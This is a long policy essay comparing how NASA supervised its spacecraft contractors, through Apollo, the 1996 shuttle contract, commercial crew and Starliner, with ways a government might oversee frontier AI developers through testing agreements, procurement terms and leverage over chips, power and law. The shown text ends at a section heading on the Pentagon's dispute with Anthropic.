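# Overseeing Private AI Developers the Way NASA Oversaw Contractors

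## How NASA works with contractors, and why the model is proposed for AI

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the US civilian space agency, has hired private companies to design and build most of its spacecraft since its founding in 1958. It remains answerable to Congress and the public for the astronauts on board.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now in a partly similar position, though it got there differently. A few private companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments fear what those models could do if people misused them or lost control of them, but they own neither the models nor the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, called this unusual because the state had played a large part in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Government involvement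 in AI has grown since then, and NASA's long experience of supervising companies it does not own is one obvious source of methods.

### How NASA divides the work

NASA's own employees, who are federal civil servants, set a mission's goals, write its requirements, choose the companies and make the final decision to launch. Companies do most of the design and manufacturing, and their staff also work beside civil servants at NASA's centers. Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that contractors make up 75% of the agency's workforce, according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. He attributed this reliance to an assumed limit, dating back a few decades, on civil service jobs at particular centers.

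That headcount share does not show who is in charge. In the 1960s, according to the trade site New Space Economy (2026), NASA developed, owned and operated America's space systems, and industry built hardware to government specifications. NASA could insist on this arrangement because it had the money. Its budget reached $5.2 billion in 1965, more than 4% of all federal spending.

Isaacman now wants to bring some of the work back into NASA. Under a February 2026 directive, which appears in NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive* (2026), "a strong core of civil servants" would handle the most complex engineering and operations, while contractors would cover non-core areas and surges in demand. One aim is for NASA to be able to build and repair critical components itself. The agency starts from a weakened position because about 4,000 civil servants, around a fifth of the workforce, left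 in 2025, according to Payload's *NASA to Grow Civil Servant Workforce Under Isaacman*.

### The contracting terms

Among other things, a NASA contract sets who pays when the work runs over budget and how closely the government supervises it. Five terms cover most of this.

| Term | Meaning | Example from spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | The company that holds the main contract with the government and answers for its subcontractors' work | Grumman was prime contractor for the Apollo lunar module, and other firms supplied its engines |
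| Oversight | The government directs or approves the contractor's work and can require changes | NASA control boards ruled on changes to the space shuttle's design before contractors made them |
| Insight | The government watches the work through data, reviews and visits, without approving each step | NASA engineers followed SpaceX's development of the Crew Dragon capsule while SpaceX made most of the design decisions |
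| Cost-plus contract | The government pays the contractor's costs and a fee, so it bears most overruns | Lockheed Martin developed the Orion capsule on these terms, and NASA paid for most of the growth in cost |
| Fixed-price contract | The contractor receives an agreed sum, usually at milestones, and bears most overruns | Boeing agreed in 2014 to develop its Starliner capsule for a fixed price and has since absorbed more than a billion dollars in losses |

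Oversight tends to go with cost-plus contracts and insight with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA already covers the contractor's costs, so it can order a change and pay for it. Under a fixed-price contract, NASA has to negotiate any change that goes beyond the agreed requirements and usually has to pay extra, so it has reason to watch more and direct less. But a government could pay a fixed price and still reserve the right to approve particular steps, provided it wrote that right into the contract at the start.

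Each payment method also gives the company a different incentive. A cost-plus contractor loses little by being slow. A fixed-price contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it can profit by testing less.

Closer supervision has drawbacks too. *A Vigorous Explorer Program*, a 2009 paper in favor of NASA's small Explorer science missions, quotes an earlier study of missions each led by a single scientist. After a series of failures in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the paper reports, NASA imposed additional formal reviews on all its missions, although none of the failures had been in scientist-led ones. Project teams complained that these reviews had minimal value and took time from critical work. The teams had an interest in complaining, since they were the ones under review. Still, the study's recommendation was moderate: NASA should not hold small missions to the requirements it sets for large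 ones, and should pick small missions whose risks it understands well.

### Challenger, Columbia and Starliner

Two fatal accidents and one near-accident dominate any discussion of how well NASA supervises its contractors.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recounts that the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching because they feared the rubber O-ring seals could fail in the cold.

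The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the left wing during launch sixteen days earlier, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage.

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, when it took two to the International Space Station. On the way, several thrusters failed and helium leaked from its propulsion system. NASA judged the capsule too risky for the return trip, brought it back empty that September, and flew the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

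NASA owned both shuttles, whereas Boeing owns Starliner and was selling NASA a transport service. Problems have therefore occurred under both the older arrangement and the newer one.

### Government sponsorship without nationalization

Nationalization means the government takes ownership and control of a company. In government-sponsored AI work, the government funds frontier development, buys its results or formally supports it, but the company stays private. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a case near the high end of government involvement, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) into a single project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this might not require nationalizing companies, because the government could in theory use emergency powers to monopolize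 the necessary computing resources.

Many of the options between private control and nationalization give the government influence over a lab's decisions rather than shares in it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States will move in stages. The government would first learn more about the labs' work through reporting, model evaluations and security requirements, then attach conditions to training and release. Classified development work and priority access to chips and power would come later, and outright takeover would remain an option in a crisis. On this view, the result would probably resemble the defense industry, with private ownership combined with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency.

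The US body closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration, which had decided to call AI "Super Intelligence", renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

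CAISI's main job is to test models for abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is also responsible for assessing foreign models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to examine models before their public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

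In NASA's terms, CAISI has some insight but no oversight. Its agreements are voluntary, and so are the improvements that result from what it learns. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 kept this approach by rejecting licensing and setting up a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. In September, President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact for the industry (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

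CAISI's place in the government is also unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

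### The proposals nearest to a NASA model

"Soft nationalization" is the loosest of the proposals and, strictly speaking, a forecast. The AI governance researchers who introduced the phrase in 2024 expected the US government to tighten its control over frontier developers gradually as security worries grew, with full ownership as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of policy tools, ranging from monitoring a lab's daily operations to limiting its customers and computing power to taking government shareholdings. They thought full nationalization was unlikely because the parent companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had integrated their AI labs into the rest of their business.

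Critics answered that such obstacles would shrink quickly if officials came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous. The researchers replied that ownership and control are separate, and that a government worried about cyberattacks or weapons may need to control only certain uses. That distinction makes NASA relevant, but the researchers built their list from national security tools rather than modeling it on NASA.

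The comparison of AI development to Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, arose in opposition to a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both examples come from *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of nuclear analogies in AI policy.

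Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article on the legal and policy site Lawfare, argue that Apollo is the better template. By their estimate each program took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or some $100 billion in today's terms. The Manhattan Project was military, classified and aimed at a single weapon. Apollo was civilian and public, and its technology spread into many other uses. Chessen and Martell's case rests on three claims:

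- People will adopt AI only if they trust it, and secrecy destroys trust. Their warning example is nuclear power, which lost public support in the United States despite causing, by their count, 11 deaths in 70 years.
- A race to build the biggest centralized project would favor China, which is good at large infrastructure.
- The gains from a general-purpose technology go to the country that puts it to use most widely, so a program should spend on education, civilian applications, data and energy as well as on the models.

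For safety, their plan includes a research budget and rigorous testing in partnership with industry. They borrow Apollo's name and openness but do not discuss how NASA supervised its contractors, who could halt a launch, or what went wrong on the shuttle. Choosing Apollo over the Manhattan Project would not settle how government and industry should share the work, because the Manhattan Project also relied on contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

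*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes furthest toward a joint enterprise. It proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies pool money to build very large computing clusters and carry out frontier training runs on them together. Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks above it on security, and the private project ranks first only on feasibility, where the partnership ranks last. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an open debate.

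Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor and allied governments pay in by tiers. Belfield concedes that the program is notorious for delays and overruns. Belfield considers the International Space Station, in which NASA is a partner, a poorer fit because frontier AI has far more military use and would be much harder to share with rivals. In discussing ideas for domestic regulation, Belfield cites rocket launches as an example of a risky activity that needs approval beforehand. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, not NASA, approves commercial launches.

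*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) uses Apollo procurement as a case study and credits strict safety and performance requirements with making contractors more capable and aerospace technology more reliable. However, the paper treats the Federal Acquisition Regulation as the framework for NASA's procurement, and that regulation took effect only in 1984, after Apollo had ended. Demanding specifications also did not prevent the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test in 1967.

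*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* examines failures, using Challenger to explain how an organization can come to accept a known defect because nothing has gone wrong yet. Its cases were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they can show how this happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

### Machines made to order, products made for everyone

NASA specified the machines it bought. It required the lunar module to land two astronauts on the Moon, shelter them and lift them back into lunar orbit. Grumman built the vehicle, and NASA was the only customer. NASA could refuse delivery, demand a redesign or decide not to fly it.

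Frontier AI developers decide what to build, fund it largely with investors' money, and sell it to businesses, governments and the public. A general-purpose model has no single mission for an inspector to check it against, since the same model may draft a letter, write software or search other people's software for security holes. If a government declines to buy the model, the company can still release it.

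Even when a government buys AI from a private developer, it may not set all the terms. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 this led to a confrontation with the Pentagon, which The Cairo Review interprets as a dispute over who may define the limits of acceptable use. Companies that NASA hired to build spacecraft had little reason to raise this question.

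NASA has become somewhat more like an ordinary customer. SpaceX owns Crew Dragon and sells flights on it to private buyers. But NASA paid for most of the capsule's development and wrote the safety requirements it had to meet before NASA astronauts could fly in it. By contrast, no government commissioned ChatGPT or Claude, or wrote the specification for either.

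## Deciding in the contract who answers for safety

NASA has used three main arrangements with the companies that build and run its spacecraft. They differ in who owns the design, who pays for cost overruns and who checks that the craft is safe, but much less in who has to answer to Congress and the public when someone dies.

| | Government-owned design under cost-plus contracts (Apollo, early shuttle) | Space Flight Operations Contract (shuttle, from 1996) | Fixed-price purchase of services (cargo from 2006, crew from 2014) |
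|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the design | NASA | NASA | The company |
| Who bears overruns | NASA | Mostly NASA, though the company kept a share of any savings | Mostly the company |
| Who certifies safety | NASA, whose own staff inspected the work | NASA, which relied more on the contractor's inspections | NASA, against requirements that it wrote and the company chose how to meet |
| Who answers for a death | NASA | NASA | NASA, for its own astronauts and the station's crew |

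### Apollo and the early shuttle

NASA used the government-owned model for every American spacecraft that carried people, from the Mercury capsules of the early 1960s to the shuttle, according to its fact sheet on newer arrangements (NASA, 2015). Under this model, the agency's own engineers oversaw every part of development.

North American Aviation built the Apollo command and service modules, which took crews to lunar orbit and back. According to NASA, its $938.4 million contract was the largest single research and development contract in the country up to then. A 1964 amendment for more spacecraft and test articles raised the total to over $1.4 billion. In January 1966 NASA changed the terms to cost-plus-incentive-fee, so it still covered the company's costs but varied the fee with results. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft, NASA decided on a similar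 change for Grumman's lunar module after Grumman fell short on cost and schedule.

The Apollo 1 fire came a year after the change to North American's contract. A Senate committee noted in a 1968 report, excerpted on NASA's history pages, that the agency had already had schedule, cost and performance problems with the company. Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, had led a detailed review of the company's management and recommended many changes. NASA therefore had the authority to direct its contractor and a good idea that something was wrong, but three astronauts still died. Congress directed its reforms at NASA, requiring new safety offices in the agency and creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside committee that reviews NASA's safety work, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official report on the loss of the shuttle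 Columbia.

### The 1996 shuttle contract

NASA rewrote its shuttle contracts in the 1990s because it was short of money. It had cut the shuttle's operating costs by 21% between 1991 and 1994, yet in early 1995 it expected to need $2.5 billion more over five years than the White House was likely to approve. It was also managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 companies. The Clinton administration and the Republican House both wanted to move government work into the private sector. Daniel Goldin, then NASA's administrator, also wanted to free the agency's engineers from routine flights so they could work on the space station and plans for Mars.

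Goldin asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, to lead an outside review. Kraft's group, the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team (1995), decided that the shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system" and that NASA could supervise it much less closely. They thought the response to Challenger had made managers afraid to make any decision involving risk, which had led to a large parallel safety organization. They also complained that no single organization felt responsible for the whole operation, but their concern was that nobody was pressing for lower costs. They recommended one prime contractor, which "must be willing to assume responsibility for safe and productive operations". NASA would guarantee not to burden the company with unnecessary oversight.

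Three of the six team members had held senior posts at shuttle contractors. One had been president of a division of Rockwell, which soon won half of the new business.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected in May 1995 that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA had always used two engineering teams at Kennedy, one from the contractor and one from the government, to catch each other's errors. The method was expensive, but Garcia believed it was the main reason the shuttle had a better record than other launch vehicles.

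Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two biggest shuttle operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance to bid for the contract. Four potential contractors made submissions, but in November 1995 NASA chose to negotiate only with United Space Alliance. The Space Flight Operations Contract took effect on October 1, 1996. The Associated Press, in the Roanoke Times (1996), put its value at $7 billion over six years, while O’Dell, in *Shuttle Deal Could Reach $12 Billion Over 10 Years*, gave $6.3 billion. Both expected about $12 billion if NASA used two optional extensions. By 2003 the estimate was $12.8 billion with only one extension.

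NASA continued to reimburse United Space Alliance's costs, Spaceflight Now reported when the agency took up the last extension, so NASA still carried most of the risk of an overrun. But the company earned its profit differently. It kept 35 cents of every dollar it saved, and NASA kept 65. It could earn performance fees only after passing a series of safety "gates", which NASA intended to stop it from saving money at the expense of the crew.

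The Columbia Accident Investigation Board set out how the two sides divided the work:

- United Space Alliance inspected and modified the orbiters, assembled the boosters and attached the tank. It also trained astronauts and flight controllers, integrated the flight software, and ran launch and recovery operations.
- NASA owned the shuttles and supplied the main engines, fuel tanks and booster segments. It managed the overall safety process, audited the contractor, and decided whether to launch.

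In practice, the contractor took over "oversight" of production and safety, and NASA kept "insight" through reviews, audits and performance figures. NASA withdrew its staff from hands-on engineering and inspection of tasks it considered non-critical.

When something went wrong with a shuttle on the ground, United Space Alliance classified the problem as "in-family" or "out-of-family". In-family problems were generally ones that engineers had solved before or that did not affect a critical safety function. The company could fix these and return the part to its specification without asking NASA. If a problem was out-of-family, meaning new or critical, the company had to discuss the cause and remedy with NASA. NASA kept its authority over changes to specifications, but the company decided at the outset which problems NASA would help to judge.

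In early 1996, according to FlightGlobal, the safety panel warned that NASA was raising the risk of a serious accident, and that the risk would probably be "unacceptable" without a pause in the handover. The White House then requested a full review. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996), published that November, concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks in flight or on the ground, and that the contract appeared comprehensive and workable.

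The approval came with many conditions. The panel wanted NASA to keep people on the work floor, because audits and performance figures could not replace them, and to have the final say on whether a problem was in-family. It regretted that the company's safety inspectors at Kennedy still reported to the manager in charge of getting the shuttle ready, as they had under the previous contractor. Until then, those inspectors could also raise concerns through government colleagues, but NASA was now removing many of those colleagues. The panel thought the arrangement was working partly because experienced people on both sides trusted one another. It advised NASA not to be misled by early success, since the real test would come when those people had left and pressure for profit had grown.

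After the loss of Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary". The board concluded that the contract had transferred substantial safety responsibility to the private sector. Together with cuts in government inspections and the loss of NASA's own engineers, the contract had made an already troubled safety system "simultaneously weaker and more complex". The board was a little harsh on the panel, which had predicted much of this. But NASA could quote the panel's favorable conclusion and treat its conditions as advice.

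The board blamed the contract for leaving NASA more dependent on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find, track and resolve problems, but the contract did not directly cause the accident. The foam that struck Columbia's wing came from the external tank, and the Marshall Space Flight Center had successfully resisted handing the tank contract to United Space Alliance. NASA's own managers turned down the requests for images. The contract also saved less than its supporters had promised. They had forecast savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but one estimate put the total for the first six years at a little over $1 billion.

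Some people inside NASA thought the 1996 contract was flawed because it split responsibility, and that NASA should finish transferring that responsibility to the private sector. In September 2001, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, proposed moving 700 to 900 NASA employees, including astronauts, flight directors, the launch director and the staff responsible for safety, into a single private organization. NASA would still have assessed safety independently, through audits and surveillance. The Bush administration was still studying ways to bring in more private management when Columbia was lost.

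### Buying rides to the space station

Starting in 2006, NASA tried buying transport instead of vehicles. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), an official NASA history, describes the cargo program that began the change. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, compared it to hiring a builder for a custom house and paying when the foundation is done, again when the roof is on, and for the last time only when the house is finished. Companies designed and owned their rockets and capsules, raised much of the money themselves, and covered any extra cost of reaching a milestone.

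NASA used Space Act Agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and limit how far the agency can direct a company. *NASA Funded Space Act Agreements*, a letter to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office, explains that NASA's policy lets it fund work this way only when no other instrument, such as a contract, would achieve its objectives.

The program cost NASA $788 million. SpaceX put in $454 million alongside $396 million from the government, and Orbital Sciences put in $590 million alongside $425 million from NASA and other public sources. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended its $207 million agreement after paying $32 million. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cost about $400 million to develop, whereas estimates from NASA's cost model had ranged from $443 million to roughly $4 billion.

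The fixed terms did not entirely protect the government from rising costs. NASA had planned to spend $500 million and added $288 million to reduce risk and speed up the work. The House Science Committee (2011) complained that NASA had by then spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a demonstration flight to the station. That figure included $466 million toward the later delivery contracts. SpaceX reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013.

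NASA imposed few requirements on how the cargo vehicles worked, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not NASA, licensed the demonstration launches. But a capsule collision could kill the crew aboard the station, so NASA wrote several hundred safety and interface requirements for anything that could endanger it and checked compliance as strictly as it would under any other contract.

NASA also began its crew program with Space Act Agreements. Between 2010 and 2012 it gave companies money and expert feedback, but they were free to ignore its requirements for carrying astronauts. To make those requirements binding, NASA had to switch to ordinary federal contracts. In 2012 it paid Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada about $10 million each to work out how they would prove compliance. In September 2014 it signed firm fixed-price contracts, worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion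 with SpaceX, for finished systems that NASA would certify.

Under these contracts NASA owned neither capsule, but it was still answerable for the crews. The astronauts were its own employees, whom it had assigned to the flight, and it retained the decision to let them fly. It also had to certify the spacecraft itself, through its human-rating certification, because no regulator does. The FAA's launch licenses protect people on the ground, and a 2004 law sharply limited the agency's power to make rules for the safety of those on board. Supporters of the new model liked to say that NASA was buying a ticket, not a vehicle, but an airline passenger can buy a ticket without inspecting the plane because the FAA has already certified it.

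Starliner tested this division of responsibility. Boeing owned the capsule, but NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview from the agency's inspector general, also lists NASA's failings. According to a June 2026 audit, NASA had been overconfident in Boeing, accepted unrealistic schedules and paid the company $128 million too early. In 2019 the same office had questioned $187 million in payments meant to make up for Boeing's delays. NASA has since spent millions more to move up SpaceX flights in place of Boeing's. Boeing covered most of the overruns, but NASA paid part of the cost of the delays and had to explain the mishap.

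### Contract forms for frontier AI

A government can use four kinds of agreement to settle who is responsible for a frontier model. Two leave responsibility almost entirely with the developer, one puts it on the government, and the fourth, ordinary procurement, divides it according to who is using the model.

CAISI now has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Because it cannot delay a release, the developer alone is responsible for the decision to go ahead. NASA did something similar in 2011, when it signed unfunded Space Act Agreements with United Launch Alliance and two other companies. NASA reviewed designs and offered advice but did not certify anything.

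People may mistake a government test for government approval. If a model that CAISI had tested later caused a disaster, officials would face questions about a release they had no power to stop. The government and the developer could reduce this risk by recording which abilities the testers did and did not examine. They would also need to agree on who decides whether a newly discovered problem is serious enough to report, because the 1996 shuttle contract left that first judgment to the contractor.

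The Defense Department can use a flexible research agreement known in US law as an "other transaction", which is similar to NASA's Space Act Agreement. In mid-2025 it used this form to offer OpenAI and Anthropic up to $200 million each for prototypes. Officials could make safety results into paid milestones, such as demonstrating that outsiders cannot steal a model or that a monitoring system catches specified kinds of misbehavior. A developer that missed a milestone would lose only the payment, so it would remain responsible for the model and free to release it. This arrangement suits research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance, but NASA's experience with crews suggests that it is not enough once the government intends to trust people's lives to the result.

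In a privately run government laboratory, the government owns the site and the equipment and pays a company or university to run them. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA on these terms, and contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories for the Energy Department. In such an AI laboratory, the government could own the trained model. It would decide whether anyone used the model, so it would also answer for the consequences. The contractor might carry little of the financial risk. For example, under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department indemnifies its contractors against claims from the public after a nuclear accident.

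Having a contractor operate a government-owned laboratory appeals to people who think that no company should profit from releasing a dangerous model, but the government still has to watch the contractor. Rockwell ran the government's Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in Colorado until 1989 and later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes there. Kraft's team considered this arrangement for the shuttle and set it aside because it would have taken too long to work out. A new AI laboratory would face the same delay, and it would do nothing about the models that companies kept training for themselves.

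In ordinary procurement, an agency buys access to a model under federal purchasing rules and attaches conditions. For off-the-shelf commercial products, those rules have traditionally relied on the seller's own quality checks instead of government inspection. But no regulator certifies frontier models, so an agency that buys one is in the position NASA was in with Crew Dragon. If the agency uses the model to guide weapons, run a power grid or decide who receives a benefit, it will have to answer for the result, so it needs to write its own requirements and check that the model meets them.

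That responsibility covers only the agency's own use. Most of the people a frontier model could harm are neither government employees nor government customers. They are like people who live under a rocket's flight path, whom a launch license protects whether or not NASA is a customer. The United States has no such license for frontier models, and the executive order of June 2026 rejected the idea.

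### What Apollo procurement proves

*AI Governance through Markets* makes the most ambitious case for procurement as a safety tool. It argues that a very large buyer can change how a whole industry works by setting strict conditions, as the US military does with its $916 billion budget.

The Apollo program shows that a government can get extraordinary machines from private companies by specifying exactly what it wants, but the Apollo 1 fire is evidence against the idea that the specifications made the work safe. NASA also had engineers overseeing every part of development, so nobody can separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the engineers enforcing it. The 1996 shuttle contract is a better guide to what written terms can do by themselves, because NASA kept safety conditions in the contract while withdrawing many of its inspectors. The board that investigated the Columbia accident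 thought this weakened the safety system.

The paper adds that SpaceX and Boeing maintain comparably strict standards today because of NASA's procurement rules. Both companies signed the same kind of fixed-price contract in the same month to meet the same NASA requirements, but the outcome evidently still depended a great deal on the company. SpaceX obtained certification for Crew Dragon in 2020, while Boeing, which received $1.6 billion more, still has not obtained it for Starliner.

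Commercial crew does support the paper on one point, since private customers who fly on Crew Dragon benefit from safety work that a government contract required. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification, which contractors need to handle certain sensitive information, is a more useful precedent for the paper than Apollo. The certification applies to a company's own computer systems rather than to the product it delivers, so a similar rule could require AI developers to protect their models from theft before they sell to the government. The paper acknowledges that the cost of complying with such rules can drive suppliers out of the market. A frontier developer could also decide that the government's business was not worth the conditions and sell only to other customers.

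## Getting leverage over companies that do not depend on government money

NASA's contractors usually accepted its terms because, for decades, nobody else wanted to buy a lunar lander or a space shuttle. They also relied on NASA for many of the facilities they needed. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, the Apollo program's Moon rocket, in a NASA plant in New Orleans, and NASA launched the finished rocket from its own pad in Florida.

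NASA also had technical expertise. Engineers at its Marshall center in Alabama built the first stages of the first two Saturn V rockets that flew, so they could judge Boeing's later ones from experience. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA pressed North American to change its management, and the company replaced the head of the division that had built the capsule.

Newer companies also depended on NASA at first. SpaceX was almost out of money in December 2008 when NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to deliver cargo. That dependence has since faded. In June 2025 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company would have about $15.5 billion in revenue that year, with only about $1.1 billion coming from NASA. The same week, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring the Dragon capsule, the only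 dependable American spacecraft NASA had for taking astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

The leading AI developers have never needed the government's money as SpaceX did in 2008.

### How small the government's share is

Congress gave NASA $24.44 billion for fiscal 2026, and the agency can also draw on a separate $10 billion spread over six years, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), an article for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration. Four technology companies planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly 30 times NASA's budget, according to figures Fortune published that October. Some of that spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI, but even a fraction of it would far exceed NASA's budget.

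| | Amount |
|---|---|
| NASA's budget, fiscal 2026 | $24.4 billion |
| Amazon's planned capital spending, 2026 | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet's (Google's parent company) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft's | about $170 billion |
| Meta's | up to $145 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion |
| The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic | up to $0.2 billion |

NASA had much more leverage in the 1960s. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the agency spent about 0.8% of US economic output at Apollo's peak, which would be $244 billion a year today. Even that budget would be only a third of what the four companies plan to spend.

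Federal AI contracts are tiny compared with AI developers' revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $185 million a day, so the agreement was worth at most about 26 hours of revenue.

Suppose a government signs a much larger contract, for $1 billion, and holds back 20%, or $200 million, until the developer passes its safety tests. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the government would be withholding about a day and a half of revenue. If the company expected to gain more than $200 million by skipping the tests, it could afford to give up the payment. The $50 billion figure is close to Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, which was approaching $47 billion,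 according to Fortune (2026). By the third quarter it was about $68 billion.

Comparing the holdback with revenue slightly understates its effect, because these companies also have enormous costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so losing another $200 million would have been noticeable. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. To do that, it needs chips, electricity and investors who trust its prospects, and the government can affect all three.

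### What the government can offer

Electricity may be the government's best source of leverage. Berg and Ho calculated that a single national AI project could need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the United States could supply that much if the government gave the project's orders for generating equipment priority over all others. Private developers want the same help, along with the other items on The Cairo Review's list: chips, building permits, and access to foreign markets.

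The government can also use its land as leverage. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centers and new power plants. These sites are the closest thing the government has to NASA's launch pads, because it can put conditions in the leases, such as letting inspectors in or meeting a security standard. But developers can also build on private land, where states, counties and utilities control many of the approvals they need.

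Officials can offer information that no company can buy. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to steal models, and cleared government scientists can test a model's knowledge of weapons against classified facts. But the government restricts who may see this information. The blogger jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, warns in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that security clearances would divide a lab's staff and slow its research.

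Congress could offer AI developers liability protection for reporting dangerous behavior in their models. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. Banks and utilities value that protection so much that they want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The current temporary extension expires on December 11, 2026. Protecting AI developers from liability for the harm their models do would give the government more leverage, but it would also be more dangerous, since fear of lawsuits is one reason for companies to be careful.

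In jhallard's view, money and legal protection are the quickest forms of leverage to use but seldom the strongest, because a lab's progress depends more on its researchers and hardware. A developer can also turn down an offer of money or legal protection, but not an order.

### What the government can order

The best-known power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president pay companies to expand production and require them to fill government orders first. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump used the act for its traditional purpose, building up weapon supplies after the conflict with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

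Trump has also named the act as one of the existing laws that would let the government rein in dangerous AI. Phillips (2026) reported in September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that experts cautioned that nobody had tried such laws on frontier models. The act was also due to expire in December. It is an awkward fit for safety oversight because officials have mostly used it to get companies to produce more of something, or sooner, whereas a safety overseer would often want a company to slow down. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

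Two other powers had more effect in 2026. The government used a supplier designation against Anthropic in March and export controls against it in June, with very different results.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

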